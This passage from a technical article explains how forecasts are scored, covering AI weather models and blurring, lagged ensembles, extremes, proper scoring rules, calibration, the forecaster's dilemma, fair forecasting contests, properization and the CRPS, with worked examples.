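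The UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute tried the same loss on their own network. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) report in *FastNet* that it reduced blurring but could slightly raise the RMSE when used alone. Combining it with a penalty on errors in horizontal gradients brought the squared error back very close to that of the model trained on squared error, while the maps stayed sharper. The increase in squared error can be small because most of the energy in a weather map is in large features, whose coherence is close to 1, so forecasting them at full amplitude adds little error.

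### One possible future

A sharp map is still a point forecast, even though it looks more like real weather. In the example with two towns, a sharp forecast puts a 20-knot storm at A and nothing at B, so a harbour master at B would see no reason to prepare for a storm that has a 50% chance of arriving. The smooth forecast gives 10 knots at each town, a wind that neither will have. A predictive distribution would give each town a 50% chance of 20 knots.

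Physics-based forecasting centres get such a distribution from an ensemble. Researchers can also build ensembles from deterministic AI models, but the results depend on how they vary the starting conditions. Brenowitz and colleagues wanted a comparison that didn't require tuning these choices, so they used an old method called lagged ensembles. They grouped nine forecasts of the same moment, each started 12 hours after the previous one. For a nominal lead time of five days, the members have lead times from three to seven days. Some members start after the nominal start time, so the ensemble works for tests on past weather but not for live forecasts.

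They applied the method to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES with forecasts from 2018. When forecasts were scored individually, both AI models had lower RMSE than HRES, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. When forecasts were scored as ensembles, the three models were almost level on the CRPS and on the RMSE of the ensemble mean. Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS at many lead times for one standard measure of the large-scale flow. Part of GraphCast's single-forecast advantage came from smoothing, and averaging nine forecasts smooths the other models too.

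GraphCast's lagged ensemble was also under-dispersed, meaning its spread was too small for its error. Even in a good lagged ensemble, spread and error need not match exactly, because its members are not equally accurate. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore judged GraphCast's lagged ensemble against that of HRES.

They suspected the long training chains, because a model trained to minimise squared error three days ahead learns to remove whatever it cannot predict that far ahead. To test this, they trained a different network, SFNO, on chains of increasing length, from one step to 11. Longer chains lowered the RMSE of single forecasts substantially but improved the CRPS much less, and each increase in length reduced the spread at a given level of error. A finer internal grid widened the spread but did not significantly improve skill.

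Subich and colleagues used the same kind of lagged ensemble to test whether sharper forecasts make better distributions. The table gives the CRPS at a lead time of 7.5 days for the published GraphCast and three versions with the same extra training but different losses.

| Variable | Published model | Squared error | Absolute error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (K) | 1.003 | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.935 |
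| Humidity (g/kg) | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.624 | 0.634 |
| Eastward wind (m/s) | 1.904 | 1.886 | 1.859 | 1.882 |

The adjusted loss widened the ensemble's spread and gave the best temperature score, but most of that gain came from the extra training alone. For humidity and wind, the model trained on absolute error scored best, although its maps were still too smooth. For rain, the adjusted loss worsened the CRPS at short lead times. The loss treats each scale as if its waves were normally distributed, but rainfall is patchy and never negative.

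A good ensemble does not strictly need sharp members. Subich and colleagues cite one that combined 29 separately trained networks with varied starting conditions and was well calibrated, although each network's forecasts were too smooth. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that every perturbation method tested improved the probabilistic skill of deterministic AI models. The resulting ensembles still lacked the spatial variability of physics-based ones, particularly for rain.

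### Extremes in smooth forecasts

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, compared with physics-based models, AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records are broken, and by how much. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) discuss this study and object that most studies of this kind compare a conditional mean with HRES, a single simulated future. Even a perfect conditional mean forecasts records less often than they occur.

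Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days adds a further bias, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would do well, as the false alarms on other days would not count.

A muted forecast can still indicate that an extreme outcome is much more likely than usual. Suppose an outcome is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a perfect mean forecast has a correlation of 0.6 with it. The outcome is above 3 on about one day in 740, but the forecast almost never is. A forecast above 1.8 is as rare as an outcome above 3. When the forecast is 1.8, the predictive distribution has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the chance of an outcome above 3 is 6.7%, about 50 times the usual chance. Anyone who knows how past forecasts related to outcomes can calculate this probability.

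Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used this idea to compare GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES on the weather of 2020. For each model, place and lead time, they converted the point forecasts into the predictive distributions with the lowest average CRPS, provided that a higher forecast never led to a lower distribution. A model that ranks the days correctly is therefore not penalised for understating the peaks. They then scored only the part of each distribution beyond an extreme threshold, including on days when nothing extreme happened.

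GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extreme pressure, temperature, wind and rain in most settings. The ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose, even to record levels. The method fitted the distributions to the same outcomes used to score them, so a forecaster working in real time would recover less of the information in the forecasts than these results show.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the conversion by comparing ECMWF's ensemble with GenCast and FGN, two AI models that produce ensembles directly. In 2022, 39–45% of record heat observations over land were above every member of ECMWF's ensemble, depending on the lead time, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. The AI ensembles' probabilities for these heat records were close to correct but slightly too high, while about 48% more records occurred than ECMWF's ensemble implied. These results contrast with Garg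 and colleagues' argument that all data-driven models systematically underestimate record-breaking extremes.

The size of the AI models' advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. These figures use ECMWF's operational analysis. When Wessel and colleagues checked against weather stations, both AI models still missed fewer records (50–52%, compared with 62–63%). The gap was much smaller against ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble was better at some lead times. The test covers one year and one variable, and does not show whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or rainfall beyond anything in their training data.

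## What makes a scoring rule proper

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow is 70% likely and has to state a probability $p$. Let $y$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The penalty could be the distance $|y - p|$ or its square, $(y - p)^2$, which forecasters call the Brier score. Stating 70% minimises the forecaster's expected penalty under the Brier score but not under the absolute distance.

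Under the absolute penalty, the forecaster expects to lose

$$0.7\,(1 - p) + 0.3\,p = 0.7 - 0.4\,p.$$

Each increase in $p$ lowers this, so the best report is 100%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

$$0.7\,(1 - p)^2 + 0.3\,p^2 = (p - 0.7)^2 + 0.21,$$

which is lowest at exactly 70%.

| Stated chance of rain | 0% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute penalty | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
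| Expected Brier score | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Suppose an outcome is 1 with probability 70% and 0 otherwise. A forecaster minimises expected absolute error by reporting the median, which is 1, and expected squared error by reporting the mean, which is the true probability, 0.7. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) note in *Properization* that machine-learning researchers sometimes rate classifiers by the average of $|y - p|$, where $y$ is the outcome and $p$ is the forecast probability. A classifier tuned to that measure would learn to answer only 0 or 1.

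### Proper and strictly proper

The same test applies to forecasts of any quantity. Let $S(F, y)$ be the penalty for issuing the predictive distribution $F$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $S(F, G)$ be its expected value when the outcome follows the distribution $G$. The scoring rule is proper if

$$S(G, G) \le S(F, G)$$

for all the distributions $F$ and $G$ under consideration. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F = G$.

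If $G$ is what the forecaster believes, the inequality means that a false report cannot lower the penalty the forecaster expects. If $G$ is the true distribution, it means that nobody can beat a forecaster who knows it, on average. (Some writers reverse the sign and treat higher scores as better.)

Squared error applied to the mean of a predictive distribution is proper but not strictly proper. Its expected value depends on the reported distribution only through its mean, so every distribution with the right mean has the same expected score as the true one, as the narrow and wide forecasters did. For the cakes, a forecast that demand will certainly be 10 scores as well as the true distribution, and so does one that gives 0 and 20 cakes an even chance each. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that squared error is strictly proper when all the distributions under consideration have the same shape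 and differ only in position, because the mean then determines the whole distribution. The same is true for rain. Adding the variance of $F$ to the penalty, as the MSE of ensemble members does, makes the rule improper.

### From Brier to a general theory

The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that verification systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out how a forecast will score is often easier than analysing the weather. To remedy this, he proposed a score for probabilities. Its original form adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score.

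Brier applied his score to ten actual rain forecasts and got 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast would have been 30%, with a score of 0.42. A constant 20% would have scored 0.44.

In *Rational Decisions* (1952), the statistician I. J. Good suggested what is now called the logarithmic score as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. Winkler and Murphy apparently introduced the word "proper" in 1968.

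McCarthy also described all the proper rules for outcomes with finitely many possible values. Savage gave a version of this result in 1971, and Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to densities the same year in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. Gneiting and Raftery proved a simpler theorem that covers outcomes of any kind in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 report published as a paper in 2007.

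### Entropy and divergence

The theorem rests on splitting the expected score into two parts:

$$S(F, G) = \underbrace{S(G, G)}_{\text{entropy } H(G)} + \underbrace{S(F, G) - S(G, G)}_{\text{divergence } d(F, G)}.$$

The entropy is the expected penalty of a forecaster who reports the true distribution, and no forecaster can expect a lower one without better information. The divergence is the extra expected penalty for reporting $F$ instead. Under a proper rule the divergence is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only when $F$ is the true distribution.

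When the true chance of rain is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the Brier score has entropy $q(1 - q)$ and divergence $(p - q)^2$. A forecast of 100% when the true chance is 70% therefore has an expected penalty of $0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30$. For squared error of the mean, the entropy is the variance and the divergence is the squared distance between the means. For the logarithmic score, the entropy is the Shannon entropy of information theory and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another.

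Entropy differs from place to place, so scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same cases. In a desert where it rains on 5% of days, someone who forecasts a 5% chance of rain every day has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. A skilled forecaster in a changeable climate may never come close to a score that low.

### Why every proper rule comes from a concave curve

For a fixed stated probability $p$, the expected penalty $q\,S(p, 1) + (1 - q)\,S(p, 0)$ is a straight line in the true probability $q$. Under a proper rule, the line for the honest report $p = q$ is the lowest at that $q$, so the entropy curve $H(q)$ is the minimum of the lines for all possible reports. A minimum of straight lines can bend only downwards, so $H(q)$ is concave.

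The line for the report $p$ touches the entropy curve at $q = p$ and never goes below it, so for a smooth curve it is the tangent there. The two penalties can be read off at its ends:

$$S(p, y) = H(p) + H'(p)\,(y - p).$$

Conversely, the tangents to any concave curve over the interval from 0 to 1 give a proper scoring rule, which is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. With $H(p) = p(1 - p)$, the slope is $1 - 2p$, and the formula gives $(1 - p)^2$ for rain and $p^2$ for no rain, which is the Brier score. With Shannon's entropy, it gives the logarithmic score.

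If the true probability is 70% and the forecaster says 90%, the tangent at 0.9 has height 0.09 and slope −0.8. At 0.7 the tangent's height is $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$ and the curve's is 0.21, so the divergence is 0.04, the gap between them. Bregman functions for point forecasts were built from convex curves and their tangents in the same way, and proper scoring rules extend that construction to whole distributions.

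A concave honest score does not by itself make a scoring rule proper. Under the absolute penalty, an honest forecaster expects $2p(1 - p)$, the same concave curve as under Brier's original score. But the line for a report of 70% has a slope of −0.4 at 0.7, where the curve has a slope of −0.8. The line therefore crosses the curve instead of touching it, so a false report can do better than an honest one.

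Concavity also means that extra information never worsens an honest forecaster's expected score. Suppose half of the 70% days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart expects a Brier score of $\tfrac12(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.17$ instead of 0.21.

### Fitting distributions with a scoring rule

A model that turns inputs $X$ into predictive distributions needs a training loss that leads to the right distribution for each input. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem, first proved by others in the early 2010s, that only proper scoring rules can guarantee this. A scoring rule is proper if and only if the true conditional distributions minimise the expected score for every possible relationship between inputs and outcomes. If the rule is strictly proper, no other distributions minimise the expected score.

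One half of the proof applies the definition separately at each value of the input. For the other half, suppose a rule is improper, so that some false distribution $F$ has a lower expected score than the true distribution $G$. If the outcome follows $G$ whatever the input, training a model with that rule would favour $F$ over $G$.

Gneiting and Raftery compared scoring rules on 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made with a five-member ensemble in the first half of 2000. The RMSE of the ensemble mean was 3.30 millibars, but the spread was only 2.13, so the ensemble was too narrow by a factor of about 1.55. They turned each ensemble into a normal distribution centred on its mean, multiplied its standard deviation by an inflation factor, and looked for the factor that gave the best score under each rule.

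| Scoring rule | Proper? | Best inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical score | Yes | 1.84 |
| Quadratic score | Yes | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | Yes | 2.41 |
| Linear score | No | 0.05 |
| Probability score | No | 0.02 |

The linear score is minus the forecast density at the outcome. The probability score, which other researchers had already used to assess ensembles, is minus the probability that the forecast gave to values within 1 millibar of the outcome. Both scores were best when an ensemble that was already too narrow was shrunk until almost no uncertainty was left.

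The linear score has the same flaw as $|y - p|$, which equals 1 minus the probability given to what happened. Both reward putting too much probability on the most likely outcome. If a forecaster believes the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, reporting that distribution gives an expected density of 0.28 at the outcome, while reporting a distribution concentrated very close to 0 gives 0.40.

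Optimising each of the four proper rules widened the ensemble, but by different amounts. No single widening factor makes these distributions correct, and although every proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, the rules can rank incorrect distributions differently.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In the strict version, the outcomes on all the days when the forecaster issued the same distribution follow that distribution. A weaker version, common for continuous quantities, requires only that outcomes fall below the 10% quantile of the forecasts on 10% of days, below the 20% quantile on 20% of days, and so on.

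Brier compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, so the forecaster needed to adjust the probability scale. Brier also warned that forecasts that match observed frequencies are not necessarily useful, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Meteorologists call this long-run distribution the climatological forecast. It lacks sharpness, meaning its probability is not concentrated on a narrow range of outcomes. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes, so it is not useful without calibration. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of probabilistic forecasting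 as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

Their simulation of three interval forecasters shows how little a calibration check can reveal. If the simulated quantity is currently $x$, its next value is normally distributed with mean $x/2$ and standard deviation $|1 + x/2|$. Each forecaster issued 100,000 intervals meant to contain the next value 95% of the time. The last column gives a proper score for intervals, which penalises width and adds a penalty for each miss in proportion to its size.

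| Interval | Outcomes inside | Average width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true conditional distribution | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| From the long-run distribution, always the same | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three intervals cover 95% of outcomes almost exactly. The constant interval is too wide in quiet periods and too narrow in volatile ones. The narrowest interval looks best on coverage and width together, but it saves width by shrinking to a single point when the uncertainty is greatest. By design, it misses those cases and makes up the coverage elsewhere. Only the score ranks the truthful forecaster first.

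### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The average Brier score can be split into parts that separate calibration from information. Group the $n$ forecasts by their stated probability. Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts of $p_k$, let $o_k$ be the share of them that rain followed, and let $\bar{o}$ be the share of rainy days overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1 - \bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

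Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster's groups separate wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency of wet days.

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days, and a forecaster can sort the days into 60 on which it rains 10% of the time and 40 on which it rains 60% of the time. The table compares a constant forecast with the ways the forecaster could report this.

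| Report for the drier days / wetter days | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% / 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0% / 100% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 60% / 10% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The forecaster who rounds to 0% and 100% knows more than the one who always says 30%, but scores worse. The last forecaster has swapped the labels and scores worst of all, although the swap leaves the resolution unchanged. Anyone with a record of those forecasts could relabel them and lower the score to 0.15.

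Waghmare and Ziegel give the general version for any proper rule, with divergences in place of the squared differences and the entropy of the long-run distribution in place of the uncertainty term. They call the parts miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. In practice, the observed frequencies have to be estimated. If a forecaster uses many different probabilities, few cases share each one, and chance alone can make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated.

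### Judging only the disasters

In April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In October 2012 a court found six scientists and a government official guilty of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's reduced two-year sentence. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) cite this case as an example of judging forecasters only after a disaster, and show that doing so can discredit even the best possible forecast.

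Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity with a long-run distribution of N(0,1). A signal $\mu$, which changes from case to case, accounts for a third of its variance. The perfect forecaster sees the signal and reports the correct distribution, centred on $\mu$. The unconditional forecaster always reports N(0,1). The extremist sees the signal but shifts the correct distribution up by 2.5. The researchers scored all three with the CRPS, first on all 10,000 cases and then only on outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%.

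| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

If forecasts are scored only on cases with extreme outcomes, a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of extremes beats one who scores better over all cases. This happens with both the squared error and the logarithmic score, so using a proper rule does not prevent the reversal when someone chooses the cases by their outcomes.

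Ignoring some outcomes when scoring forecasts means multiplying the score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome. If the original rule is proper and the forecaster believes in the density $g(y)$, the best report under the weighted rule is the density proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$. When the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best report is the forecaster's distribution conditional on the outcome being above the threshold. This report gives no probability to outcomes below the threshold, even if the forecaster thinks they are likely.

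*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries at midday and then asks whether its forecast was too low. The forecast usually is too low on such days, even if the shop's forecasts are calibrated, because the shop is looking only at days when demand was unusually high. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's point forecast averages only 0.67 when the outcome is 2.

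Sorting the cases by forecast instead of outcome removes this bias. Across the cases where the perfect forecaster predicts 1, the outcomes average 1. The shop could take all the days when it forecast high demand and check whether demand was, on average, as high as forecast.

An evaluator can emphasise extremes fairly by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. The CRPS adds up Brier scores for the events "the outcome is at or below $z$" over all thresholds $z$. The threshold-weighted CRPS in this example counts only thresholds above 1.64, but it counts them on every day. Each false alarm now worsens the extremist's score, and the extremist comes last again. Lerch and colleagues also discuss versions of the logarithmic score that work similarly.

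Their further simulations suggest that such weighting is often unnecessary. In tests of whether one forecaster was better than another, the ordinary logarithmic score usually detected the difference at least as well as the weighted scores. The dilemma also weakens as the outcome becomes more predictable. With a strong enough signal, the perfect forecaster scores best even when only extreme cases are evaluated.

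### Paying only the winner

Contests distort reports in another way, because an entrant wants to beat the others, whatever the score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters of a single event. One believes its probability is 80%, and the other reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95%, they win if it happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

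The winner of a 2017 contest on the machine-learning site Kaggle used this approach. The contest asked for probabilities in a college basketball tournament and gave prizes to the top five entrants. He modelled both the games and the other entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner without randomness, honest reporting cannot always be strictly the best strategy. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but a report can affect who wins in only finitely many ways, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth.

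Their fix is a lottery whose odds depend on a proper score. With two forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning can be set at one half plus half the amount by which their Brier score beats the other's. In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80%, and 49.4% by reporting 95%. The honest report gives the higher chance, but the better forecaster wins only slightly more often than in a coin toss. Under mild conditions, no other truthful contest for two forecasters and one event does better.

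With many events, the organisers can run one lottery for each event and award the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 100%. The incentive to be honest then depends on the events being independent, meaning that learning about one would not change a forecaster's beliefs about another.

Exaggeration does not always harm the organisers. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which the simple average of contestants' strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of their honest ones. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts outperform simple averages in practice and can use honest reports.

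A common rescaling can also make a proper score improper. To compare forecasters in different climates, meteorologists often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's average score divided by that of a reference forecast. Suppose the reference is a constant 30% and the evaluation covers one day. The reference has a Brier score of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it does not, so dividing by it magnifies the penalty more on dry days. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain then gets the best expected skill score by reporting 30%. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that the gain from this hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

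### Properization

Many improper rules can be repaired by working out the best false report on the forecaster's behalf. For each distribution $F$, let $F^*$ be the report with the lowest expected penalty under the improper rule $S$ for someone who believes $F$. Brehmer and Gneiting define the properized rule as

$$S^*(F, y) = S(F^*, y).$$

The forecaster reports $F$, and the rule replaces it with $F^*$ before scoring. If the forecaster believes $G$, no report has a lower expected penalty than $G^*$, and an honest report of $G$ is scored as $G^*$. The new rule is therefore proper. Gneiting's Mr. Bayes did the same calculation for himself when he learned the error measure and tailored his report to it.

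Properizing $|y - p|$ turns every probability above 50% into 100% and every one below into 0%. The penalty is then 1 when the likelier outcome fails to occur and 0 otherwise, and its average is the error rate that people use to judge classifiers. This rule is proper, so forecasters can't expect to gain by misreporting their probabilities. It is not strictly proper, because reports of 51% and 99% always get the same penalty, which leaves forecasters no incentive to be precise.

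Properizing the MSE of ensemble members gives the squared error of their mean. If an evaluator multiplies the logarithmic score by a weight that depends on the outcome, properizing the result gives one of the weighted logarithmic scores that Lerch and colleagues discuss.

The method works only if a best false report exists. It fails for the linear score, because for many beliefs an even narrower density always does better. It also fails for the squared error divided by the forecast variance, $(y - m_F)^2/\sigma_F^2$, when the variance has no upper limit, because the forecaster can always lower the penalty by reporting a larger variance.

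### What propriety does not guarantee

Propriety concerns average scores, so an overconfident forecaster can come out ahead over a short record even under a strictly proper rule. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 100% beats one who says 70% on rainy days, with a Brier score of 0 against 0.09, but loses on dry days, with 1 against 0.49. Over ten independent days like this, the overconfident forecaster has the better total about 15% of the time, and over thirty days about 3%.

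Proper rules can also disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this disagreement can persist however much data there is. For a yes-or-no event, looking at the people who use the forecast shows where the disagreement comes from.

Suppose rain would do \$1 of damage to an uncovered market stall, and covering the stall costs $c$ dollars. The owner should cover it when the chance of rain is above $c$. Compared with an owner who knew the weather in advance, one who trusts the forecast $p$ loses $1 - c$ if it rains on an uncovered stall and $c$ if the stall is covered on a dry day. Now average over many owners whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

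$$\text{rain: } \int_p^1 (1 - c)\,dc = \tfrac12 (1 - p)^2, \qquad \text{dry: } \int_0^p c\,dc = \tfrac12\, p^2.$$

This is half the Brier score. The same calculation with a weight of $1/[c(1 - c)]$, which emphasises owners whose costs are close to 0 or 1, gives the logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery credit Mark Schervish with showing in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of this kind. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them honestly serves all the owners best, so every proper score ranks that forecaster first. But of two imperfect forecasters, one may be better for owners with cheap covers and the other for owners with expensive ones.

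A forecast with a good average score can also be badly wrong about very rare events. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, for any distribution, another exists with almost the same expected score but a different kind of tail. For example, mixing in a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing from a distribution with far larger extremes barely changes most scores but can completely change the probability of the most extreme outcomes.

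## The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies squared error to a forecast's probabilities at every possible threshold. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and it has the same units as the outcome, such as cakes or degrees. Matheson and Winkler proposed it in 1976, and Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular scoring rule in meteorology for continuous quantities.

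### Squared error at every threshold

Pick a threshold $z$ and record only whether the outcome is at or below it, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Squared error leads a forecaster to report the mean, and the mean of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1. The best report is therefore $P(Y \le z)$, which is the CDF at $z$. Doing this at every threshold recovers the whole CDF. The CRPS adds up the squared errors over all thresholds:

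$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ is at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise.

The CDF of cake demand changes only at the five possible values, so the integral is a sum of the areas of rectangles. Suppose customers ask for 8 cakes.

| Thresholds | 6 to 8 | 8 to 10 | 10 to 12 | 12 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
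| Forecast CDF | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Outcome at or below threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared gap | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Width in cakes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Contribution | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The CRPS is 0.60 cakes. For demands of 6, 10, 12 and 24 it is 1.80, 1.00, 2.20 and 11.80.

If the outcome follows the distribution $G$, the expected score is

$$\int G(z)\,[1 - G(z)]\,dz + \int \bigl(F(z) - G(z)\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

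The first integral is the entropy, which is 2.20 for the cakes. The second is the divergence, which is zero only if the two CDFs agree.

A point forecast $x$ is a distribution whose CDF jumps from 0 to 1 at $x$. It differs from the step function of the outcome $y$ only between $x$ and $y$, where the gap is 1, so its CRPS is the absolute error, $|x - y|$. We can therefore use the CRPS to compare point forecasts with predictive distributions. In the baker's week, with demands of 8, 6, 10, 8 and 24, forecasting 10 cakes every day gave a mean absolute error of 4.4, and forecasting 8 gave 4.0. The predictive distribution, issued unchanged each day, had an average CRPS of 3.16.

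### Distance from the outcome and credit for spread

The CRPS has a second form that needs no integral over thresholds. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the forecast distribution. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome. The second term lowers the score in proportion to the average distance between the draws themselves.

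To see that the two forms agree, note that the distance between two numbers is the total length of the thresholds that separate them. A threshold above $y$ separates $X$ from $y$ with probability $1 - F$, and a threshold below $y$ does so with probability $F$. The squared gaps in the first form can be written as

$$(1 - F)^2 = (1 - F) - F(1 - F), \qquad F^2 = F - F(1 - F).$$

Over all thresholds, the first terms on the right add up to $\mathbb{E}|X - y|$. A threshold separates $X$ from $X'$ with probability $2F(1 - F)$, so the remaining terms add up to half of $\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$. For the cakes and a demand of 8, $\mathbb{E}|X - y|$ is 2.8 and half of $\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$ is 2.2, so the difference is 0.6, as before.

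The factor of one half makes the rule proper. If the score gave no credit for spread, a forecaster would do best to put all the draws at the median, and if it gave full credit, they could lower the score without limit by widening the distribution.

### The average over many buyers

The third form uses quantile loss, which charges $\alpha$ for each unit of under-forecasting and $1 - \alpha$ for each unit of over-forecasting. Write $q_\alpha$ for the forecast's quantile at level $\alpha$ and $S_\alpha$ for the quantile loss. Then

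$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 S_\alpha(q_\alpha, y)\,d\alpha.$$

For a point forecast, every quantile is the same number, the integral is half the absolute error, and the 2 restores the whole. (scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, a documentation page for a software library, omits the 2.)

In this form, the CRPS can be read as the average cost, in dollars, to many buyers who rely on the forecast to stock the same product. Each buyer's cost per unit short and cost per unit left over add up to \$2, and the split between the two is uniformly distributed across buyers. A buyer who loses \$1.80 per unit short and \$0.20 per unit left over orders the forecast's 90% quantile.

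Epidemic forecasters often publish a median and several prediction intervals instead of a full distribution, and they score them with the weighted interval score. This score is twice the average quantile loss over the published quantiles, so with many evenly spaced levels it approaches the CRPS.

Suppose a forecast of next week's hospital admissions has a median of 100 and an 80% interval from 70 to 150, and 160 patients arrive. The quantile losses are $0.1 \times 90 = 9$ for the lower end, $0.5 \times 60 = 30$ for the median and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for the upper end. They sum to 48, so the weighted interval score is $2 \times 48/3 = 32$ patients. The two ends contribute 18 of the 48, with 8 from the width of the interval and 10 because admissions exceeded its upper end by 10.

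### Scores for normal forecasts

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral has an exact solution. With $w = (y - \mu)/\sigma$, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and CDF of N(0,1),

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[w\,\bigl(2\Phi(w) - 1\bigr) + 2\varphi(w) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

The table applies this to the three forecasters who gave the correct mean of 0 for an outcome that follows N(0,1), and to a point forecast of 0.

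| Forecast | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (standard deviation 1/3) | 0.08 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 2.81 | 0.653 |
| Accurate (1) | 0.23 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 2.44 | 0.564 |
| Wide (3) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.81 | 0.831 |
| Point forecast 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.798 |

The narrow forecaster scores better than the accurate one when the outcome is close to 0, and the wide forecaster scores better when it is far from 0, so we can identify the accurate forecast only by comparing average scores.

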